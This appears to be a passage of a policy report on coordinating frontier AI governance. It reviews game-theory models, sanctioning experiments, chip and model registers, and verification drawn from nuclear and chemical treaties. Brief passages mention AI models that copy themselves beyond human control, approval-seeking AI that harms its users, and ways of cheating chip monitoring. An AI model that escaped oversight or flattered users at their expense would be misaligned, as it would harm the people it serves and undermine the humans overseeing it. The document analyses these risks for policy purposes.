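In the paper's main simulation, a player earns 2 if everyone contributes and nobody pays for enforcement. The enforcement fund's fee of 0.7 reduces this to 1.3, which is still more than the 1 a player earns by staying out. If the fee were above 1, players would earn more by staying out.

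Sigmund and colleagues' result is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because it depends on players being able to stay out of the joint project. When participation was compulsory, free riders took over. In their model, a player who stays out earns the same whatever the others do, but a country that builds no frontier models can still be harmed by an accident with someone else's model.

Very large groups are another obstacle. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that enforcement funds rarely emerge in such groups, but that a fund that rewards cooperation can make them possible before fading away itself. Frontier AI has few developers, so it has less need of this remedy.

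### Getting the first members

Even a body that would benefit everyone may never form. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models this with a group of 20 people who share a resource. Each person can free-ride, contribute 1 unit, or contribute and also monitor the others. Each monitor makes five checks, and the monitors split a fifth of all contributions as pay.

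A free rider's expected fine rises by 0.25 with each monitor. Free-riding saves 1 unit, so it stops paying once there are at least five monitors. Whether the group can afford five depends on the cost of a check. If all 20 contribute, the monitors have 4 units to share:

- At 0.1 per check, a monitor's work costs 0.5, and the money covers eight monitors.
- At 0.5 per check, it costs 2.5, and the money covers only one, who deters nobody.

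In the simulations, the institution fails from almost any starting point when the cost of checking is high. When the cost is low, the institution can last, but a group that starts with too few contributors and monitors still returns to universal free-riding. Lowering the cost of checking therefore makes a central body easier to sustain, but the body still needs enough members at the start.

Anagnou and colleagues propose that mistaken beliefs about fines could help. By their formula, three monitors are enough to make contributing look worthwhile if people overestimate the expected fine by half, but the group needs six if people underestimate it by a quarter. They also find that random errors help even when the errors favour neither side. That claim is doubtful, because the simulated errors multiply the expected fine by anything from a quarter to four, and such multipliers average well above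 1. The benefit may therefore just come from overestimation.

Expectations seem to matter outside the model too, since many American companies reported their owners even while courts had suspended the requirement to do so. A body with a firm start date and known penalties could also attract early members. The effect probably weakens if the body never imposes the penalties, as with overdue clinical trial results.

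### When regulating a race helps

The benefit of a body also depends on how dangerous the activity is. Han and colleagues modelled this for AI in 2020, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, extend their work. Two companies race for a large prize. A company that skips precautions works s times as fast, but it may cause a disaster that costs it the prize. Let p be the chance that no disaster happens. If the cost of the precautions is small compared with the prize, the expected payoffs, measured in prizes per unit of time, are:

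| | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 1/2 | 0 |
| Company skips precautions | ps | ps/2 |

The two companies together do better with precautions if ps is below 1. But suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to take precautions or skip them. It then expects 1/4 from taking them and 3ps/4 from skipping them, so it will take them only if ps is below 1/3.

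If skipping precautions doubles a company's speed, whether a regulator can help depends on the risk of disaster. Below 50%, the companies gain more from speed than they lose from the risk, and Han and colleagues describe forcing them to slow down as over-regulation. Between 50% and about 83%, the companies race even though both would be better off if neither did, so a regulator can help them. Above 83%, they take precautions without being told to.

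These percentages are far too high to guide governments, because the calculation counts only the companies' losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk. The model is more useful for showing that companies that want precautions may still need an outsider to enforce them. It also supports part of the case for waiting, since a regulator that doesn't know the risk can slow down harmless work.

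### Paying the inspectors

Bova and colleagues add private inspectors to the model. The government licenses them and requires every AI company to hire one. A thorough inspector spends more on tools and staff than it earns from its clients, while a careless one breaks even and catches nobody. Companies can see how thorough their inspector is before they decide whether to take precautions.

Paying inspectors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail to keep them thorough. If a thorough inspector deters its clients from taking risks, it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses money. It then stops being thorough, and the companies go back to taking risks.

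Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Suppose thorough work costs an inspector 1 and the government pays 2. A thorough inspector keeps 1, while a careless one gets nothing because its clients take risks and the government finds out. The government needs experts who can discover what an inspector missed, so using private inspectors would not save it the cost of hiring experts.

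New York's office recovers its costs from developers whether or not it finds violations. This avoids the problem with bounties, but it also gives the office no financial reason to search more thoroughly.

A body with a limited budget has to divide its money between attracting members and getting them to keep their commitments. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulates pairs of firms that can commit to adopting different technologies instead of competing with the same one. At every budget tested, rewarding firms for keeping the commitment produced more coordination than punishing them for breaking it. In the version where the advanced technology was most profitable, coordination fell almost to zero when most of a reward budget was spent on getting firms to sign. A body could therefore sign up many members and still produce little coordination.

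The simulation assumes that a reward and a punishment of the same size cost the institution the same amount. This assumption favours rewards, because a fine that deters everyone never has to be imposed, while the institution has to pay a reward each time a firm complies.

### Adoption against a deadline

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models adoption with a time limit. People in a community choose between an AI system that seeks their approval and one that checks each request for harm before acting. The second is less convenient, but by talking to each other, people gradually learn how much harm the first does.

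The checked system almost always takes over once adoption passes a tipping point, but until then people drift back to the approval-seeking system. Meanwhile, the community is using up a limited resource, which could be money, computing power or patience. If too many members are independent, the resource runs out before enough of them have switched.

The model contains no regulator, so it applies to a central body only by analogy. Its most relevant result is probably that once the checked system dominates, the community cannot go back, even if the check measures the wrong kind of harm. A body built around a poor measure of risk could be similarly hard to replace.

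### Do people avoid sanctions at first?

Laboratory experiments can show whether people behave as these models assume. In one of the best-known, published in *Science* in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach put 84 people into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common project. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among its members. In the community with sanctions, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

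The share choosing the sanctioning institution rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last. The abstract's claim that "the entire population migrates successively to the sanctioning institution" (quoted in Giberson 2006) is therefore a slight exaggeration.

A much larger replication casts doubt on the initial reluctance. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories.

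| Laboratory | Chose sanctions in the first round | Chose sanctions in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% |

In all seven laboratories, more than half the participants chose sanctions immediately. The later movement towards sanctions was much more consistent, although weak in Oxford. Lo Iacono and colleagues counted the original result as fully replicated in five of the seven.

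In every experiment, people in the community with sanctions also earned less at first. In the original, they averaged 36.7 tokens a round before round 5, against 42.6 in the other community. After round 5 they averaged 47.1, against 41.4. At those averages, someone who chose sanctions from the start would have recovered the early losses by about round 10. The replications were similar, except that in Valencia people with sanctions earned more only after round 10.

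A round has no fixed length outside the laboratory. Five rounds take 15 months if each corresponds to a quarterly report, or five years if each corresponds to a yearly one. Five years is also how long the rules last in the first example. Frequent reporting might therefore help a body prove its worth sooner, but it also costs more.

Participants in the experiment could learn more easily than AI companies could, because they saw the average earnings of both communities and could switch every round. The sanctions also worked from the first round, so the results don't show how long people will wait for an institution that is still hiring staff. Finally, members punished each other directly, without a central body.

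### Choosing a central body in the laboratory

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested Sigmund and colleagues' predictions on groups of five. In the main part, each player could stay out of a common project and receive €0.40, or take part and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 3.1 and shared the result among the participants. Players could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" fund that fined each free rider €1, or pay €0.50 per person to fine free riders themselves.

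People who contributed but paid for no punishment faced no fine for ten rounds, then faced one for the next 15. After that change, in the eight groups that could punish either directly or through a fund, the fund became dominant. In the last ten rounds, a majority paid into it 87.5% of the time, and almost nobody punished directly.

In the groups that had only the fund, the change cut average income by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round, not much more than a player could get by staying out. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the fund expensive to see whether people would choose stability over income. The researchers, not the players, also introduced the fines for not paying, so the experiment shows that people will support a costly body under such a rule, but not that they would agree to the rule.

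Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied that agreement in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, a 2006 working paper whose final version was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their money to a common project. The organisation formed only if all the willing players then agreed to it, and its members split a small cost. Outsiders also benefited from the project and could keep their own money.

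In one version, each of the four players started a round with 20 points, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each player. With no organisation and no contributions, everyone kept 20. If three players formed an organisation, each earned about 23.3, while an outsider who contributed nothing earned 44. Three self-interested players should still accept, because 23.3 is more than 20. Standard theory predicts an organisation of exactly three, for the same reason that seven members stayed in the cost-sharing example.

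The players mostly refused to set up an organisation unless everyone joined. Of the 95 organisations they formed in this version, 79 included all four players. When everyone was willing to join, they set up the organisation 69% of the time. When one or two were unwilling, the others set it up less than 23% of the time, giving up money to avoid supporting a free rider. In a second version with higher returns, these rates were 91% and less than 38%. Cooperation improved with practice, and by the final rounds between 70% and 100% of groups had an organisation.

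The success depended on the groups being small. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that such institutions almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve members instead of four. Demanding terms can also put people off. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm) found that few players joined a coalition that required members to do everything in their shared interest. That doesn't prove that a less demanding coalition would attract more players.

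### Few and unequal players

The experiments only partly support the common view that frontier AI is easy to coordinate because so few companies matter. The ten or so companies with the most advanced models fall within the range of group sizes where Detemple and Kosfeld found that institutions almost never formed. A body of three or four governments would be closer to the size that worked. The limit on group size may be higher in practice, because companies and governments have lawyers, long relationships and the ability to negotiate, which the students in the laboratory mostly lacked.

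If a major player stays out, the others could refuse to join, as in Kosfeld and colleagues' groups. Kosfeld and colleagues give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he didn't think the protocol would succeed without it. Countries could react the same way to a register without the United States or China, even if its remaining members would gain from it.

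The EU's Code of Practice is a partial counterexample, since most of the leading American companies signed it even though Meta refused. But the AI Act also binds Meta, so it could not escape the underlying duties by refusing to sign. This suggests that companies accept further commitments more easily when a legal minimum applies to everyone.

Inequality can also make adoption easier. In the cost-sharing example, a single party that gained 35 would pay the whole cost of 30 and wouldn't need the first six members to trust each other. A rich government or company could similarly finance a body in its early years. Funding a body doesn't give it authority, however, and rivals may distrust inspectors paid by the market leader. The leader may also have the most to lose, because its filings contain the most valuable secrets.

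### Harm that cannot be undone

People in the experiments learned to value sanctions partly by losing tokens without them. If frontier AI causes an irreversible disaster, its victims will have no later chance to apply that lesson. Suppose, for illustration, that such a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year until a body is working. If the body started after 3.4 years, the latest worthwhile start in the first example, there would be a 16% chance that the disaster happened first.

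This strengthens the case for starting before everyone is convinced, if the body would prevent the disaster. A register that only records names would hardly change the 5%. An ineffective body could do harm if governments relied on it and neglected other precautions. The possibility of irreversible harm makes both speed and enforcement more valuable, even though enforcement takes longer to set up.

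### Voluntary accords

Companies can agree on some precautions without a central body, as the six signatories of the White House accord did in September 2026. Such an agreement might delay a central body by making it seem unnecessary. If an accord already delivered 6 of the 10 units of yearly benefit in the first example, a body would add only 4 a year at the same cost, and the latest worthwhile start would fall from 3.4 years to one year. Companies that dislike enforcement therefore have an incentive to offer an accord, but the delay does less harm if the accord really delivers most of the benefit.

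An accord can also make a central body easier to set up. If companies have already hired outside auditors and agreed on what to record, the set-up cost might fall from 6 to 2. If the accord replaced none of the body's benefit, the latest worthwhile start would then move later, to 3.8 years, and the body would probably take less time to set up. Sigmund and colleagues see possible intermediate stages towards a central fund in experiments where people choose or vote on ways to punish each other.

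Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the companies set up. They would save a central body months of work by using auditors who report in a common format and whose reports a regulator could later demand. Private promises that each company interprets for itself would save it very little work, and could still lead legislators to wait.

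## How long would an international register of models and chips take?

A national register covers only the developers and computers that its government can reach. A company can train a model in another country and sell access from there, and Chinese developers have already rented chips in overseas data centres.

Rival governments also have little reason to trust each other's filings. The answers to the 2024 US survey were confidential, so they couldn't reassure China. Sending China copies would not have helped much, because, as Ansari points out, the EU, the US and Britain all relied on compute figures from the companies themselves and had no independent technical way to check them. A government might also leave its own military projects off the register.

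An international register would need up to three kinds of entry.

| Entry | What it would record | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Developer, training compute, test results | Whether the developer left a model out |
| Large clusters | Site, owner, number and type of chips | Whether several small sites are training one model together |
| Chips | Identity number, owner, current site | What the chip is computing |

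*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most detailed study of how states could check such entries. Scher and Thiergart would start with the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. An agency could record each new chip as it leaves the factory. The millions of chips already in use are harder to find because nobody has kept a central list.

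Even a complete list of chips wouldn't show what they are doing. Inspectors would have to add up the computing time they could account for and see whether enough was left over for a hidden training run. To rule one out, they need

unverified chip-hours × operations per chip-hour < compute threshold

Suppose a country has a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and a million chips provide 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the country's computing time over a year to rule out one such run. Working together, 10,000 unregistered chips could complete it in about 290 days.

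### Nuclear inspection

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established almost 44 months later, and it took another three and a half years to adopt its first safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

| Date | Step | What took the time |
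|---|---|---|
| December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes the agency | An American plan for international control had failed in 1946 |
| July 1957 | The agency's statute takes effect | The Soviet Union first insisted on a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, and then governments had to negotiate the statute |
| January 1961 | The agency's board adopts its first safeguards, for small reactors only | India and the Soviet Union objected to intrusive rules |
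| March 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | Washington and Moscow disagreed about sharing nuclear weapons within NATO, and 43 states then had to ratify |
| April 1971 | The board approves a standard inspection agreement for treaty members | Industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted to limit what inspectors could see |
| May 1997 | The board adopts the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Most governments saw no need for it until 1991 |

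Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme changed their minds. Iraq had joined the treaty and let inspectors into the facilities it declared, including some at a research centre called Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, it was working on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called "93+2" because it was supposed to take two years. It took four, because the agency needed new legal authority for some of the changes. The resulting protocol lets inspectors ask about many more activities and visit places that a state has not declared as nuclear sites. Each state decides whether to accept it. The United States signed its own version in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009.

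An AI agency that visited only declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited. It could count every chip at those sites correctly and still miss an undeclared data centre.

### Chemical weapons

Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons treaty in 1980. The first inspections under the treaty took place 17 years later.

| Date | Step | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
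| September 1992 | Negotiators finish the text | The Soviet Union resisted inspections on demand until 1987, and Western governments then worried about exposing their own sites |
| January 1993 | 130 states sign within three days | Little, once the text existed |
| April 1997 | The convention takes effect | 65 states had to ratify, and the text then required a wait of 180 days |
| June 1997 | Inspections begin | Little, because a preparatory commission had already trained inspectors |
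| 2000 | American chemical companies file their first declarations | Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and officials finished the rules in December 1999 |

The treaty took effect 51 months after it was signed. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than 150-fold in that time. The United States then submitted its companies' declarations about three years late because it had not turned the treaty into domestic law. An international AI register would also depend on national laws.

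The convention dealt with secrecy through what negotiators called managed access. A country under inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Inspectors can still take samples to test for chemicals. Inspectors at a data centre would need to check the computers themselves, so an AI agreement would need different protections.

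Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. No country used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared making a false accusation or facing a demand for inspection in return. A similar right in an AI agreement might deter some cheating, but an agency shouldn't count on members to use it.

Agreements between two countries can move faster because they don't have to wait for dozens of ratifications. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in December 1987, and by July 1988, less than seven months later, each country's inspectors were visiting the other's bases. But negotiations had started in 1981 and had broken down for more than a year, and missiles are easier to count than training runs.

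### What inspectors could check now, and what needs new hardware

| Method | Development | Production and fitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | None | None | Available at once |
| Secure processor added beside an existing chip | 1 to 2 years | About 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| New AI chips with secure location checks | At least 2 years | More than 1 year | More than 3 years |
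| On-chip control of computation, in an estimate that Ansari cites | 18 months to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |

The first three rows come from Scher and Thiergart, who assume that governments badly want an agreement and that the likely cheats are powerful states. Under their low-tech option, countries declare the data centres that hold AI chips and keep a list of the chips and their owners. Inspectors count the chips, check that a random sample of those listed is present, and put cameras on the doors. If 1% of the chips listed at a site are missing, inspectors who look for 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

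Inspectors could also make some training impractical by restricting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to other groups. The slow connection would be enough to send answers to users, but not for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this restriction would probably need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

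The other options are attempts to replace permanent inspectors with hardware. A chip proves its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

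The chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place. Engineers must therefore protect the key from a state that has the chip in its own laboratory, and designing and testing this protection takes most of the development time. Rival states must also be confident that nobody built a secret weakness into the design.

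A small processor next to an existing chip would be quicker to develop because it can be simple and doesn't need the latest factories. A sealed case around both could destroy the AI chip if someone tampered with it. But technicians would need access to every chip to install the processors, so the inspections and the chip register would have to come first to locate the chips.

The longest estimate appears in Ansari's 2026 paper on hardware, but he took it from a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues. His own review suggests that the difficulty is making a chip's operation counters secure, rather than finding room for them. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. H100s already contain counters, but their makers intended them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari also cites a finding that no working prototype of a secure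 version existed.

Scher and Thiergart's "more than a year" and Ansari's four years for new chips to spread can both be right. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and all the growth came from new chips, they would make up half the stock after one year, three-quarters after two and 94% after four. But the old chips could all still be running. In the example of the million chips, fewer than 1% of them would be enough for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspections would be easier once most of the stock was new, but inspectors would still need to find the old chips.

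Governments that only want to catch smugglers can accept weaker checks and move sooner. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Nvidia had developed optional location software by December 2025. China would have little reason to trust either system, since Americans would control the software. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres among the new tests of relations with China, but that rule doesn't require chips to report their location.

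### An atomic agency for AI

One well-developed proposal is by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, who would build four institutions on top of each other:

1. National rules under which companies notify their government before a frontier training run and report large data centres. These could later grow into approval before training and audits of data centres.
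2. An International AI Agency that sets common safeguards and checks whether countries meet them. It would begin with joint model tests by national AI safety institutes, and inspections would come last.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would start with an identity number and a register entry for each of the most advanced chips, then add records of who has held each one, random audits and security features on the chips.
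4. A joint project in which the United States and its allies train frontier models themselves.

The plan depends on controlling access to chips. A country could not import the best ones unless the agency had certified its national rules. Belfield thinks this can work because the supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

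Belfield expects construction to take "years or decades", as it did for nuclear energy, but argues that each step is modest and that governments had already taken the first ones. One of those was the American reporting requirement, which Trump revoked four months after the paper appeared. Because each stage of the plan builds on the last, reversing an early step can undermine the later ones.

The offer of chips may be less attractive to China than it was in 2024. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he's right, access to American chips could still have some value in a negotiation.

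### A treaty to stop the race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants much stronger limits. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to lead to human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Under its draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Several models from 2025 had already passed the 10^24 limit, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

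The coalition would first locate existing chips through company reports, supply records, power use, informants and intelligence agencies. It would then move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuous access. It would also track new chips from the factory. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Later, secure hardware could replace some of the inspections. The paper includes a plan for introducing these measures in stages.

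Inspectors would have to look closely to enforce the limit of 16 chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so a small unmonitored site could carry out a run that needed approval without anyone noticing. That site would take about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations, but five such sites connected well enough to train together would reach it in a year.

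The draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a limit on compute alone becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The treaty therefore goes far beyond a register, but a government that only wanted to know how many chips each owner has could adopt its methods for finding chips without its prohibitions.

### Objections to inspection

The most immediate political problem is letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Scher and Thiergart concede that this will be difficult, but note that nuclear weapons treaties have also involved continuous monitoring. They also suggest that owners could move their chips to fewer sites without giving up ownership, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit. These sites would be attractive targets for theft or attack, so guards would have to protect them.

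Companies and governments have good reasons to fear that inspections would expose their secrets. To confirm what a chip computed, an inspector may have to rerun part of the job, which means handling the model or its data. This could be done in a data centre that both sides trust, or in protected areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted centre "a tall order" and doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. Counting chips reveals far less, so it is the easiest part to start with.

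Ansari responds to the objection that perfect verification is impossible by arguing that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if it reliably shows tampering. Much nuclear inspection works this way. Seals on nuclear containers don't stop theft, but a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate. This standard is reasonable if other countries would act on evidence of tampering before the violator could finish a dangerous training run.

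Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry money, end America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They answer that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. This will not persuade people who think extinction is very unlikely, and people who agree about the danger may still doubt that rival states would keep the treaty. Scher and colleagues add that the political will doesn't exist yet, and that governments should have a text ready in case that changes. Preparation saved time with chemical weapons, because trained inspectors were ready to leave within weeks.

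The argument for acting jointly is stronger than the argument for these particular limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years if China paused too. Both estimates are rough and date from 2025, but they help explain why the two proposals depend so heavily on these two governments.

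### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two countries held their first AI dialogue that month as part of trade talks, according to the Chinese announcement carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for incidents.

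In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to use the next round to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He did not mention exchanging registrations, compute reports or lists of chips. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

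Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

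The two governments then set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the round took place that day or produced anything. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to registration.

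Even the incident channel depends on national reporting. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In the United States, only state laws require such reports so far.

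Neither country has much to exchange about training runs either, because Washington has no current federal list of large ones and China's two registers can miss them. The governments could start by exchanging the names of their frontier developers and a contact for each, which would need no inspectors. Even that may be ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations currently allow, according to VOA. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

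## Is an early, rough register better than a late, careful one?

An international register is probably years away, so a government that wants to know about frontier models sooner will need a national one. It can open a rough version quickly or spend longer on a better one. Advocates of speed worry that AI will change irreversibly, while advocates of waiting worry that bad rules will also be hard to undo, because legislators can leave a bad law in place for decades.

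### The case for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett, who works for MIRI, assumes governments would use roughly the methods in its draft treaty, which would limit training compute and enforce the limit by moving AI chips into monitored data centres. He lists 15 developments that could make this impossible or very costly, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

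| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Ways to cheat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing foreign inspection; lack of credible deterrence |
| With difficulty | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of newly made chips; training spread across many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
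| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new training methods and heavier use of inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive and copy themselves without people |

Dangerous models are hard to eliminate because they are easy to copy. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Officials therefore need to know about a dangerous model before its training is finished.

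Barnett adds that governments shouldn't expect a clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training what a model will be able to do, so officials may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't show that the point is close, and someone could have made the same argument in any earlier year.

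He recommends measures that governments could take now without restricting development:

- find out who holds large stocks of AI chips, and act against smuggling;
- require new chips to prove their location in order to work;
- encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips;
- keep chipmaking equipment in few countries;
- pay for research into chip monitoring that could withstand an attack by a state;
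- make developers report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect whistleblowers;
- exchange information with China about large data centres and the abilities of unreleased models.

Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them. The reporting duties would probably be a small burden, judging by Commerce's figure of about 333 hours a year for each company. Encouraging small buyers to rent could be a larger one, because universities and startups would then depend on a few cloud providers.

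The argument supports an early register of chips more clearly than one of models. No register can stop algorithms from improving, and most unregistered models are soon outdated. But a chip sold without a record may still be running in five years, and finding it then would be much harder than recording the sale.

Drug regulation shows what can happen when legislators wait for proof of harm. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, an American company began selling a liquid form of a strep throat drug in 1937 without testing whether it was toxic. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time but didn't pass one until 1938. The law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

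### The case for waiting

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 because he thought it used the wrong measure. The bill covered expensive models, and he argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised ones might become as dangerous while the law gave the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He did not object to acting before a disaster, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

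The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters or a precise model that predicts them. Estimates of the danger are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs a better justification than these estimates before it limits what people may build.

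They also warn that regulation tends to fix categories in place while the industry is still changing. A law that labels all AI in insurance as high-risk, for example, covers both software that decides claims and software that only reads scanned forms. The EU had a similar problem when general-purpose models didn't fit its proposed rules.

Officials also know more if they start later. Officials designing a register in 2023 would probably have asked developers to register models at public release and might have counted only pre-training compute. A government designing one now can ask about reinforcement learning and internal use from the start and write rules that are less likely to fail in court.

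An early rule can also be harder on small companies. Large developers already employ lawyers who can work out whether a vague duty applies to them. Five employees at a startup work about 9,000 hours a year in total, so 333 hours of reporting would take nearly 4% of their time. The current thresholds exclude nearly all such companies, but lower thresholds would start to include them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, instead of trying to control who has powerful AI. Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples such as helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their own software, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's model. Narayanan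 and Kapoor argue that restricting access would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best.

### The argument over evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues asked legislators to meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Like Hooker, they objected that the EU and US compute thresholds lacked solid evidence.

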